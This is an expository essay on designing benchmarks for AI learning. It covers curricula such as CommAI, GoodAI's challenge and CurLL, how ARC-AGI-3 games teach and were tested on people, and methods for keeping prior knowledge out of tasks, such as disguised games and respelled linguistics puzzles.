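In 2015, Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni proposed teaching and testing machines through communication. *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) refined the proposal into a concrete set of tasks. The tasks had to be related because they were designed to test whether a learner gets faster at new tasks by reusing solutions to old ones.

A CommAI learner exchanges single bits with the program that runs the test. It receives instructions and corrections in simplified English, but it first has to work out which groups of bits form letters. In the basic tasks, called CommAI-mini, it gets a rule and a string of letters and has to say whether the string follows the rule. The tasks come in five sets:

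1. The rule is "AB" and the string is "ABAB". The string is correct if it consists only of repetitions of AB. The learner has to remember one chunk of letters and compare it with the string.
2. The rule is "AB or CD". The learner makes the same comparison, but with two chunks in memory. "ABAB" is still correct.
3. The rule is "AB and CF". The learner still needs several chunks in memory, but now it also has to check that each one appears. "ABCFABAB" is correct, but "ABAB" isn't, because CF is missing.
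4. The rule is "not AB and anything". The learner looks for a chunk as before, but the string is correct only if the chunk is absent.
5. The rule can be any of the earlier ones, but the learner has to write a string that follows it. For "AB and CF", it could write "ABCF".

The letters change each time, so memorizing answers doesn't help, but the procedure carries over. Baroni and colleagues expected that a learner that could store and recombine partial solutions would master "and" faster after learning "or", and would learn to write correct strings much sooner if it could already recognize them. A learner that started from scratch on each set would not benefit this way.

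### The Gradual Learning challenge

In 2017, GoodAI turned these tasks into a contest. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) defines the contest's curriculum as a sequence of increasingly complex tasks. The researchers judged that even the CommAI-mini tasks were extremely hard for a learner with no human background knowledge and only occasional rewards, so they put simpler "micro-tasks" first, each teaching a skill that the later tasks need.

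The agent had to solve several new examples of a task in a row, each within a time limit, before it could move on. If it was too slow, it could keep exploring the example for a while, but solving it no longer counted. The agent got no signal that a new task had begun. To win, an agent had to finish the whole curriculum within 24 hours and in fewer steps than its rivals. It also had to use what it learned from earlier tasks to learn later ones faster, and still be able to solve the earlier tasks quickly.

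A chain like this needs a defensible order. Feyereisl and colleagues suggest measuring a task's complexity by how much information about the exchange so far an ideal predictor would have to store. They group all histories that lead to the same predictions into one state, then calculate the entropy of the states, which is the average information needed to specify one. A task with four equally likely states has a complexity of 2 bits, and a task with eight has a complexity of 3 bits.

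Such a measure can order tasks by complexity, but a harder task doesn't necessarily reuse anything from an easier one. For example, a three-bit task about spelling could follow a two-bit task about rhythm. Feyereisl and colleagues therefore also propose comparing different tasks' state diagrams to find shared structure. They had only preliminary results for a few tasks, and left it to future work to use complexity calculations to build better curricula.

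*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that over 500 people from 56 countries registered for the contest. They could train their agents on a public curriculum, but GoodAI tested the agents on a secret one with modified and additional tasks. Eight of the 13 submissions included a working agent. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that the most successful agent completed almost 25% of the tasks and that some spent the full 24 hours on the first one.

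Nobody won the prize for the best agent. The jury didn't choose a winner for the best idea either, but divided $7,000 among four finalists. GoodAI planned to repeat the round in 2018, but its *Round results* lists only this contest and a later one about avoiding an AI race.

### A graph of skills: CurLL

Skills branch, so a single chain of tasks can't capture how they depend on each other. Counting helps with arithmetic and with reading a chart, which may also require reading text. In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) try to write down these dependencies, using what schools expect of children.

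CurLL has five stages for ages 5 to 10. The first comes from the US Head Start program's framework for early childhood, and the others from the Cambridge primary curriculum. CurLL divides 32 skills into 128 sub-skills, then into goals, and then into more than 1,300 "indicators", which are specific things a child should be able to do. These totals count each stage separately, so they include a subject more than once if children study it every year.

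Each indicator is a point in the graph. An arrow from one indicator to another means the first is a prerequisite for the second, and a weight from 1 to 5 gives the strength of the dependency. A language model, Gemma 3, generated the arrows from descriptions of the indicators. Some are wrong, such as one from a third-stage English skill back to a second-stage science skill.

Gemma also generated the training material, 23.4 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of passages, questions and answers suited to each stage. CurLL trains a model on this text and then tests it on questions about every indicator. Testing after each stage makes the training curriculum an evaluation as well, but it measures how a model learns during training rather than how a finished system learns from the tasks in a test.

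Kalyan and colleagues trained copies of a small model with 135 million parameters in three ways:

- Independent training used the text of a single stage.
- Joint training mixed the text of all stages up to a certain point.
- Continual training used the same text as joint training, but one stage after another.

Joint and continual training use the same text and differ only in its order, so if the continual model does worse on an early stage, the gap measures forgetting. Transfer, where learning one skill helps with another, is harder to isolate. A continual model may beat an independent one on a late stage because the earlier skills helped or because it trained on more text.

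Suppose that after the second stage, a model scores 10 points higher on counting but 10 points lower on describing movements. Its average for the first stage hasn't changed, so a tester with only that average would see neither transfer nor forgetting. Scores for each indicator show both changes, and the graph's arrows show whether the second stage used counting. Gains that follow the arrows are more likely to be transfer than a general benefit of reading more.

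In the experiments, the continual models did best on later stages but did worse than the joint models on stages they had already completed. They lost the most in "Perceptual, Motor, and Physical Development" in the first stage and in "Digital Literacy" in the second. These skills had the fewest arrows leading to later skills, which suggests that later lessons keep refreshing the skills they build on.

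This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two skills, one small model and prerequisite links inferred by another model. Physical development also comes from the early-childhood framework and isn't an academic subject, so later stages may contain less text about it. Kalyan and colleagues didn't test whether being a prerequisite protects a skill better than reappearing in later stages does. The stages are also fairly similar. Models trained on one stage did well on others, and passages from the second and third stages were about equally hard to read.

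### The trade-off between dependent and independent tasks

Dependent tasks can test whether learning accumulates, but an agent that fails an early task can't show what it would have done on later ones. In GoodAI's contest, an agent that got stuck on the first task scored the same whether it would have failed all the others or solved them easily. Even an agent with a 90% chance of passing each of ten tasks has only about a 35% chance of completing the sequence.

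The early failure may have had causes other than an inability to learn. GoodAI concluded afterward that its interface had caused unnecessary technical difficulties, and that some early tasks had moved on to new examples sooner than participants wanted. Most agents never reached the later tasks, so results there couldn't show how much these problems had mattered.

Animal-AI would have produced much less information as a chain, where agents must pass each level to continue. In the comparison with children, none of the 30 agents reached the average pass mark on the third level, static obstacles, so they would all have stopped there. Nobody would have learned that Trrrrr was at the 75th percentile of the children on avoiding danger zones and at the 74th on navigating with the lights going off.

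But a profile like this doesn't show whether an agent can use what it learned in one task in the next. Beyret and colleagues left tests that require learning on the spot for a future version of Animal-AI. The tasks also aren't fully independent, because an agent that can't steer will fail nearly all of them. AI researchers can't assume, as psychologists can with animals, that an agent knows how to move around and push things. An agent may fail a tool-use test because it doesn't understand tools or because it never learned to push a box. The introductory tests help distinguish these causes, and Voudouris and colleagues excluded agents and children that did badly on the first level.

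Whether a sequence tests accumulation also depends on how the tester runs it. The children played the 40 tasks in a row and could use what they had learned, while Mecattaf and colleagues' language models started each task with no memory of the earlier ones. Keeping all 40 tasks in a model's working memory would have removed this difference, but it cost too much. We can't tell how much even the children learned along the way from their scores, because they all played the tasks in the same order and the tasks got harder.

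CurLL avoids much of the trade-off by separating the lessons from the tests. The lessons build on each other, but researchers test every model on all stages, however badly it did on the early ones. This works only if they can train the model themselves, which outsiders usually can't do with a company's finished system.

Another compromise is to use many short chains, as ARC-AGI-3 does with separate games that each have several levels. If a designer splits 100 tasks into ten chains of ten, failing the first task of a chain leaves nine others untested, rather than the 99 in a single long chain. But each chain then tests accumulation over only ten tasks, and what a system learns in one chain may not be useful in the next.

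## How does ARC-AGI-3 teach and test within a single game?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, each with at least six levels. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each, 183 in total. Players are given no explanation of a game, so they have to learn it by playing. ARC Prize designed the early levels to prepare players for the later ones.

### What the player gets

The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. After every move, the game returns the new grid, or a short sequence of grids if something moves across the screen. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

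ARC Prize's documentation lists seven actions. Four usually mean up, down, left and right. A fifth varies by game and might, for example, rotate an object. The other two are a click on any cell and an undo. Each game uses some of these actions and shows players which ones, but it doesn't show which cells respond to clicks. Players can also restart the current level. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a restart counts as a move and that players can't return to completed levels.

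The official prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains only how replies work. It doesn't explain what counts as winning, and players find out they have won a level only when the next one appears. The people who tested the games got the same information. The games also avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games test four abilities:

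- *Exploration* is getting information by acting, since the game doesn't volunteer any.
- *Modeling* is turning what happened so far into an understanding that predicts what will happen next.
- *Goal-setting* is deciding what to aim for without instructions.
- *Planning and execution* is finding a series of moves that leads to the goal, and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from two months before the launch, had a different list: exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. The current list omits memory, but players still need it to use what they learned on earlier levels.

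Players need all four abilities in every game, and the score depends only on levels completed and moves used, so a bad result doesn't show which ability was missing. Animal-AI's categories are meant to show this, but in ARC-AGI-3 it takes a separate experiment. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a difficult level of the public game ls20. With screenshots alone, the model spent all its moves on objects that did nothing. When Banwait also told it what the objects were and how they worked, it completed the level in six moves. This is a small test of one model, but on that level the model could evidently plan and had failed to work out the rules.

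### An easy start, then combinations

The first level of each game is a deliberately easy tutorial that introduces the basic way of playing without instructions. Later levels add *mechanics*, or rules about how things in the game behave, and players must combine the new ones with those they already know. ARC Prize wanted the difficulty to come from these combinations. It considered a game poorly designed if it had only one mechanic and simply got bigger, like a maze that doubles in size on every level.

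In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), AI agents read in advance that later levels often extend earlier mechanics rather than replace them. Official test takers don't get this hint and have to find out how much of their knowledge from earlier levels still applies.

Players can easily misunderstand a game and still complete a level, because their moves can work for reasons they don't understand. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) followed what AI agents believed about each game from level to level. One agent completed the first level of wa30 believing that it could push the boxes, then failed the second level because it relied on the same belief.

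Later agents in the same study wrote programs that simulated the games, so the researchers could see what carried over between levels. For level 6 of su15, an agent kept the five functions from its level-5 simulator that contained the game's general rules. It replaced the four that described the player's disc, the units that chase it, the other pieces and the winning condition. Unlike a set of unconnected puzzles, a sequence of levels requires an agent to work out which parts of what it has learned still apply.

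An ARC-AGI-3 game can't directly test whether a player has forgotten something, because players never go back to a completed level. Forgetting a mechanic matters only if a later level uses it. GoodAI's contest, by contrast, required agents to solve earlier tasks again.

### The levels of ls20

In ls20, the player moves through a maze to a goal. The player can enter the goal only if the key, a figure in the lower left corner, matches the figure on the goal. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which compares how people and a language model play the game, lists six possible shapes, four colors and four orientations, for a total of 96 keys. Stepping on special floor tiles changes the key. The player has a limited number of moves before the level restarts.

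Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe some of the levels in an early preview version. Together with the newer study, their account gives this sequence:

- **Level 1** introduces movement, the key and the goal. The player has to turn the key once and walk to the goal, which takes a person about 10 moves.
- **Level 2** adds objects that refill the supply of moves, so the player can make longer trips by planning a route past them.
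- **Level 3** adds a tile that changes the key's color.
- **Level 4** requires three changes of color and one of shape.
- **Level 5** requires three changes of color, two of shape and two turns, so the player has to adjust all three properties.

The current version has two more levels. The preview had eight in total, and on the last one the player could see only part of the board.

*Guessing Without Momentum* counts how often players stepped on each kind of tile. On level 4, all six people in the comparison changed the color exactly three times and the shape exactly once, and they took between 50 and 85 moves. They had learned what the tiles did and wasted no steps on them. In three successful plays, the language model took 66, 103 and 111 moves, and in one of them it changed the color 14 times. The model got through level 5 in only one play, in which it turned the key 19 times, although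 two turns would have been enough.

The model made its earlier mistakes despite noticing the relevant parts of the game. On level 3, it identified the new color tile in all four plays, once calling it a "color wheel", but in three of them it first walked to the goal with the wrong color and lost a life. All seven people recorded on that level went to the color tile before the turning tile. On level 1, the model turned the key five times in one play and nine in another because it thought matching the key to the goal would be enough to complete the level.

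These recordings favor humans because they don't include people who gave up earlier. Of the 13 people who tried ls20 in ARC Prize's tests, five never completed level 3. The other eight all completed levels 4 and 5, then two got stuck on level 6 and six finished the game. For these players, learning the individual mechanics seems to have been a bigger obstacle than first combining them.

### Checking that the games differ

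If many games worked like ls20, a system could learn the trick once and do well on all of them. The program-length test mentioned earlier was meant to prevent this. It rejects a pair of games if a shared solution is at least 50% shorter than two separate ones.

Suppose each of two games takes a 500-line program, with 400 lines to interpret the picture and 100 to play. A combined program needs the 400 lines only once, so it has 600 lines instead of 1,000, a 40% reduction. These games pass, and would fail only if the same 100 lines could play both, as they could if one game were a copy of the other in new colors.

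The proportions in this example are realistic for programs that read the screen. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes partial solutions for two preview games in which 80% of the code dealt with images. With a threshold of 30%, the test could reject two quite different games just because they appear on the same kind of screen.

But the test can miss similarities when one game is much simpler than the other. Suppose the separate solutions have 700 and 300 lines. The pair fails only if a program of 500 lines or fewer solves both games, but the harder game takes 700 lines on its own. Unless the 700-line solution was needlessly long, no such program exists, and the games pass even if one is a simplified version of the other. The test therefore catches little besides close copies. ARC Prize's staff also reviewed every idea before a developer built the game, and may have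 noticed similarities that the test would miss.

### Checking that luck isn't enough

Luck was a problem in the 2025 preview. Rudakov and colleagues ran a program that made 4,000 random moves in each game, and it completed six levels across the three private games. The best entry based on a language model completed five.

ARC Prize checked the full benchmark several times with random moves. In a first run of up to 50,000 moves, no level was supposed to be winnable by accident. The same rule held for all levels after the tutorial in a run of a million moves. Another million-move run covered every level, mainly to find crashes and other bugs.

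The developers also mapped levels as networks, in which each point is a state of the level and each arrow is a move from one state to another. The network let them calculate, or at least bound, the probability that random moves would complete the level. They accepted a level if that probability was no more than 1 in 10,000.

The first level of ls20 doesn't meet this threshold. Random play completes it with a probability of exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't explain the exception, but it allows random play to complete a tutorial level occasionally, so the limit presumably applies only from level 2 onward. The 50,000-move check can't have been applied strictly to tutorials either. Assuming a random attempt at this level lasts 150 moves, 50,000 moves allow 333 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61%. The exception does little harm because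 later levels count for more in the score.

A bigger limitation is that random play is a weak baseline, especially in games with clicking. A random click can land on any of 4,096 cells, and most of them may do nothing. It hits a particular 4-by-4-cell button once in 256 tries on average, so the chance of hitting three such buttons in a row is about 1 in 17 million, even if the puzzle is simple.

Slightly smarter guessing does much better than purely random play. In the preview, random play completed three levels across the public games. When Rudakov and colleagues made the program click on whole shapes instead of single cells, it completed five levels of one game and two of another. Their full method also kept a map of every state it had reached and every move it had tried. In eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 30 of the preview's 52 levels without learning any rules it could use on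 the next level. A level can pass the random-play checks and still be solvable by systematic search, which is one reason ARC Prize also counts moves.

### Testing the games on people

During the preview, ARC Prize collected data from people who played online. It couldn't be sure that their first recorded games were really their first, because they could have played anonymously before logging in. For the full benchmark, it tested people in person.

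Members of the public came to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one try at each game but could restart the current level at any time. After 20 minutes on a game they got a prompt to wrap up, and at 30 minutes they had to stop.

In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458 and doesn't explain the difference. The plan was for ten people to try each game, but the average was only about seven attempts per game. Exclusions may explain part of this shortfall, since ARC Prize didn't count attempts of 30 moves or fewer and left out people who rushed through games without much effort.

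A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people independently completed all its levels. If it failed, the developer could look at where people got stuck, watch recordings of their play and revise the game. The final benchmark includes about a third of the candidate games.

This process adjusted the curriculum to human learners, since ARC Prize kept the games in which at least two people had learned enough to finish. In Chollet's formulas, whether a curriculum is sufficient depends on the learner. AI systems might benefit from different early levels, but nobody made similar adjustments for them.

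The results for some of the public games show how much the difficulty varies:

| Game | Levels | People who tried | Completed at least half the levels | Completed all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 10 or more | 2 |

People also got stuck on different levels. In bp35, four players completed eight levels and failed only on the last. In ka59, three of the ten players didn't complete the tutorial level.

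ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve every game. Across the 25 public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the private ones, people completed all levels in 145 of 342 plays (42%). People could play only about nine games in a session, so the study doesn't show that any one person could solve all 135.

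A game can also meet the two-solver requirement when most people can't solve it. If 20% of people can solve a game, a random group of ten has a 62% chance of including at least two who can. If 10% can solve it, the chance is 26%.

Some people who failed could probably have succeeded with more patience. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes available, while the median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes. Because participants earned $5 per completed game, they had a reason to drop a difficult game and try another.

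Participants also gained experience with the format, since someone playing a ninth game had already seen eight others with the same controls and level structure. Like Harlow's monkeys, they may have learned how problems of this kind work. The published solve rates don't separate people's first games from their later ones.

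## How do designers keep prior knowledge out of the tasks?

The people who tested ARC-AGI-3's games had never seen them, but they already knew that covered objects still exist, that arrow keys move things and that games can be won. Designers can choose tasks where most of what a test-taker knows is useless. Some build tasks that need only knowledge they can expect everyone to have. Others disguise familiar material.

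### Tasks that need only shared knowledge

A test can't do without prior knowledge entirely. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that a learner has to make assumptions about its data to learn anything from them. He thinks people are born with three kinds of prior knowledge. Reflexes and other bodily knowledge are too specific to matter for most AI. A test doesn't need to control for assumptions about how to learn, such as expectations about cause and effect, because they are part of the intelligence it should measure. It should control for the third kind, knowledge about the world. Chollet admits that the boundaries are fluid, and that our innate ability to navigate could count as knowledge about the world or as a way of learning.

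For a list of this knowledge, he turned to the theory of *core knowledge*, which holds that people start life with a few mental systems on which all later learning builds. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler described four such systems in 2007, for objects, actions, numbers and space. Chollet's version is:

- **Objects and elementary physics.** Things move as connected wholes, don't appear from nowhere or vanish, and affect each other only by contact.
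- **Agents and goals.** Some things have intentions. If one shape keeps following another, we may conclude that it is chasing it.
- **Numbers.** People can compare, sort, add and subtract small quantities.
- **Geometry and topology.** This covers distance, direction, and being inside or outside something.

Chollet requires designers to list all the knowledge a test assumes and to include no task that needs anything else. He complains that designers of IQ tests never do this. His rule excludes language, learned symbols such as arrows, concepts such as "cat", and games that people may have practiced, such as chess.

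Chollet's original ARC puzzles from 2019 follow the rule closely. Each shows about three pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in a pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. The solver has to see the line as an object and expect contact to have an effect. Quantities stay below about 10. Nothing moves in the grids, so the system for agents and goals matters least, and Chollet thinks solvers may not strictly need it.

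The games in *ARC-AGI-3* contain no numerals, letters, recognizable pictures of things like flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go", so the "key" in ls20 is an abstract figure. The developers published only four-character codes for the games, not their informal names, because a name could reveal the goal. Their list of permitted knowledge adds gravity, momentum and bouncing to Chollet's but does not include a sense of number, although counting turns helps a player of ls20.

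### Is the knowledge really shared?

Psychologists don't agree on what is innate. Spelke and Kinzler themselves considered a fifth system, for social understanding, and later work extended the list to six, according to Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. In an older view, which Chollet traces through John Locke back to Aristotle, the mind is a blank slate that gets its knowledge from experience. Chollet rejects this view but notes that it has found new support in cognitive psychology. He also concedes that the exact list is an open problem and that ARC may not capture it well.

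Limiting the list of allowed prior knowledge to what is innate gives it a boundary that doesn't depend on the designers' taste, even if nobody knows exactly where the boundary is. A comparison between adults and machines arguably doesn't need this limit, because an adult who learned about gravity as a baby can use it as easily as one who was born knowing it. But if the list allowed anything most adults know, designers would have little reason to ban numerals or the meaning of a green light.

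Human players also bring experience of games. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, point out that players expect a game to have a goal and expect to progress by moving up and to the right. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games, but levels, arrow keys and move limits are gaming conventions too. This experience makes human players harder to match, so it could help explain why an AI system falls short of them, but not why one equals them.

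Language models' prior knowledge is a bigger problem. Chollet wrote that AI systems shouldn't take the test if they have more extensive prior knowledge than it assumes. Language models have learned from text about physics, puzzles and countless video games, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude them all. ARC Prize tests them anyway, and its *Results* lists top scores of 98% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in November 2026.

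The best defense of testing current models is that Chollet's formula ignores irrelevant knowledge, which is most of what they know. But knowing how games usually work might help them, as might knowing how to write a program that searches for a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the reasoning of current models, unlike human reasoning, depends on how well they know a domain. If that is correct, high scores suggest that the games are more familiar to the models than the designers intended. High scores on games that are unfamiliar to the models would be evidence against the argument. The bans on letters and pictures can't settle how familiar the games are, because they restrict what the tasks contain without restricting what the models already know.

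### Removing cues from a video game

To measure how much prior knowledge helps people, Dubey and colleagues disguised a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They made versions that looked or handled differently but had the same structure and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version. Players had up to 30 minutes and knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

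| Version | What changed | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 |
| Sideways gravity | The whole screen is rotated by 90 degrees | About 3 |
| Reversed controls | The left arrow moves the character right, and so on | About 3 |
| Strange ladders | Climbing takes an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Hidden meanings | Plain blocks replace the key, door, enemies and ladders | 4.3 |
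| Hidden footholds | Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Swapped meanings | Enemies look like coins, ladders look like fire | 6.1 |
| No similarity | As in hidden footholds, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 |
| Hidden objects | As in hidden meanings, but with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 |
| No object cues | All four kinds of visual cue are missing | 20 |

Players could tell from the pictures what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone got the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did when the key and door were plain blocks.

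In Dubey and colleagues' ranking, the most important cue is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. What particular objects mean and which surfaces can support the character rank lower. The total times exaggerate the differences, because the two partly disguised versions that took longest each lack two cues. Hiding meanings in the original game added 2.5 minutes, and then hiding the objects added another 3.4. Hiding footholds in the original game added 2.9 minutes, and then removing similarity added another 2.9.

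If these delays added up, removing all four cues would raise the average time to 13.5 minutes. The actual average was 20 minutes, probably because players who lose one cue can usually rely on the others. That figure may be too low, since many people quit before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

ARC-AGI-3 removes the meanings of pictures but keeps visible objects. When Dubey and colleagues made the same change to their game, people took more than twice as long as in the original, but still finished in under five minutes. The ranking of which knowledge helped players most also roughly matches the order in which children develop it. Babies have a basic notion of objects by 2 months and group things by similarity at 3 to 5 months, but usually can't recognize individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea that the earliest knowledge is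 the most useful in an unfamiliar game, though a single game is weak evidence.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm that starts without knowledge of the world, learns by trial and error and seeks out surprising situations. The main game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. In a first comparison, people needed about 3,000 key presses for the normal version and 6,500 for a disguised one, while the algorithm needed about 4 million for each. Hiding meanings, objects or footholds made no significant difference to the algorithm, but removing visual similarity nearly doubled the moves it needed. The researchers think this is because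 its neural network looked for the same patterns all over an image, so its design already included some prior knowledge, namely that similar-looking things are alike.

### Respelling real languages

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on disguised versions of 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for schoolchildren. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new ones. Solvers don't need to know the language, but a model may already know it. When the researchers removed the examples from one puzzle, GPT-4o still translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh.

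To make such knowledge useless, the researchers swapped the letters of each language around and replaced its name with "Language X". They couldn't swap letters at random because that could make a puzzle unsolvable. In one Turkish puzzle, for example, the ending for "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. The vowels in each pair sound alike in a way that determines the ending. Exchanging the pair *e, i* for the pair *o, u* preserves this pattern, but splitting the pairs makes the ending seem to depend on an arbitrary list of vowels. Specialists therefore wrote separate rules for every puzzle. They also kept loanwords that might help solvers get started, such as a word that sounds like "box" and means "box".

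The researchers respelled each puzzle in up to six ways. The leading models answered about 59% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-5, the best model on the respelled ones, scored 48%. Its score was 29% when the researchers counted only its worst result across the spellings of each question. On harder puzzles, the drop from original to respelled versions was larger for languages with more speakers. Scores fell by 59 percentage points on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles. We would expect this pattern if knowledge of the languages had raised the original scores.

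Khouja and colleagues also gave four models five puzzles that were not yet online. Respelling still lowered their scores by 2 to 10 points, so memorized answers alone do not explain the results. *SynthWorlds* uses a similar method for facts. It pairs a collection of texts about the real world with one about an invented world that has the same structure, so that factual knowledge helps only with the first.

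The newest models in Khouja and colleagues' tests date from 2025, and later studies of undisguised puzzles have mixed results. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted one example from each of 53 UK puzzles, usually one with a word that solvers needed and that appeared nowhere else, such as the Pali word for "is". They told three leading models to decline to answer if they lacked information, but the models rarely declined and often still answered correctly. The models may have known the languages or seen the published puzzles. They may also have reconstructed missing words from related forms, which the researchers' method for finding essential examples didn't take into account.

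*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on new puzzles from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before anyone outside its organization had seen them. Some puzzles used languages that few people speak, such as Iquito and Komnzo. Claude Opus 4.8 earned the equivalent of a gold medal from the official jury. The researchers found that leading models might have prior knowledge of some of the languages, but that it didn't significantly help them.

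The two findings are compatible, because Majmudar and Filatova's puzzles were up to 16 years old and some involved better-documented languages. New puzzles in obscure languages may not need respelling, which avoids the risk of distorting them. But they don't stay new, so designers would have to keep replacing them, whereas old puzzles can be respelled repeatedly.

### Does disguise make the tasks harder in other ways?

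Two medalists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them. But respelling could make the puzzles harder, because strange combinations of letters may be difficult to remember or compare, whatever the solver knows about the language.

To measure this, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people who spoke only English one puzzle each, half in the original spelling and half respelled. The six puzzles were easy and in little-known languages, so respelling took away almost no knowledge these people had. The average score still fell from 21.7% to 16.0%. This 5.7-point drop is a rough estimate of the difficulty that respelling itself adds. It was on the edge of statistical significance, people did slightly better on the respelled versions of two puzzles, and random guessing would have scored 9%.

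On the same puzzles, the models' average score fell by 12.8 points in one of the paper's calculations and by 8.6 in another. Both drops are larger than the human one, so the models probably lost some points because they could no longer use what they already knew. But the *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost only about as much as people did. The added difficulty could explain their whole drop on these six puzzles. That explanation is much less likely for Japanese or Finnish, because models know far more about those languages.

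Another possible cause is that models divide text into tokens, and respelled words break into unusual ones. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23, a multilingual model, by putting dashes between all the letters of the foreign words. Its score on the respelled puzzles went from 5.0% to 4.5%, and they concluded that tokens alone don't explain the effect of respelling.

Their figures don't fully support that conclusion. The dashes also cut the score on the original puzzles from 8.7% to 5.1%, about as much as respelling did, and left almost no difference between the two kinds of puzzle. The dashes may have stopped the model from recognizing the languages, or familiar chunks may be easier to reason about. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and scores this low from a single model are weak evidence for either.

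In an experiment reported in *Linguini* (2024), rewriting 16 puzzles in Cyrillic, Greek, Georgian and Armenian letters did little harm to Claude 3 Opus's performance. On 13 of them, the model did at least as well in one or more of the new scripts as in the Latin script. The Latin version was therefore strictly best on 3 of the 16, which is roughly what chance would produce if the script made no difference, since each of the five versions would be strictly best at most about a fifth of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Changing the script is also a weaker disguise than scrambling the spelling, because a model that can read Cyrillic may still recognize the words.

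Dubey and colleagues also worried that the disguised versions of their game might simply have been more confusing to look at. They used the learning algorithm as a control. It did equally well without most of the cues, so they concluded that people had slowed down because they couldn't use their knowledge. But a screen full of decoys may strain human attention without affecting a neural network, and the algorithm played a smaller game. The researchers also averaged only five successful runs per version, which could easily hide a moderate effect.

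The designers of one disguised game made an extra-hard version with no object cues, reversed gravity and scrambled controls. They found it extremely difficult, even though they knew the rules and the goal and had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Much of the difficulty must therefore have come from seeing and controlling what was happening, which suggests that disguising a game does more than remove prior knowledge.

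In a long sequence of tasks, players can also learn to see through a disguise. Players of the game with hidden footholds were slow at first, but advanced quickly once they had worked out which textures they could stand on and climb, because they could then use what they already knew about platforms and ladders. Part of what looks like fast learning in their results was therefore recognition of a familiar kind of game.

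## Can prior knowledge be measured or fixed when it cannot be kept out?

Disguising a task may not work, and it can make the task harder for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Some researchers therefore measure prior knowledge instead of trying to remove it. They test a system before and after it sees teaching material and count only the gain. Others fix prior knowledge in advance by training a model from scratch on text they have chosen.

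### Crediting the gain

A person who takes the same test twice may learn something from the first attempt. Language models don't have this problem, because a tester can use a fresh copy of the model each time. A "before and after" comparison therefore usually compares a model's results without the teaching material to its results with it.

Suppose two systems take a 100-point test, once without a textbook chapter on the subject and once with it:

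| | Before | After | Raw gain | Possible gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 70 | 85 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| System D | 5 | 60 | 55 | 95 | 58% |

C has the better final score, but D gained almost four times as much. Real systems can also rank differently on the two measures. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* lists reward and gain separately for systems that work through sequences of tasks. GPT-5.4 with in-context learning averaged 0.189 on both reward and gain. With the memory tool Mem0, its average reward was lower, at 0.148, but its average gain was higher, at 0.224.

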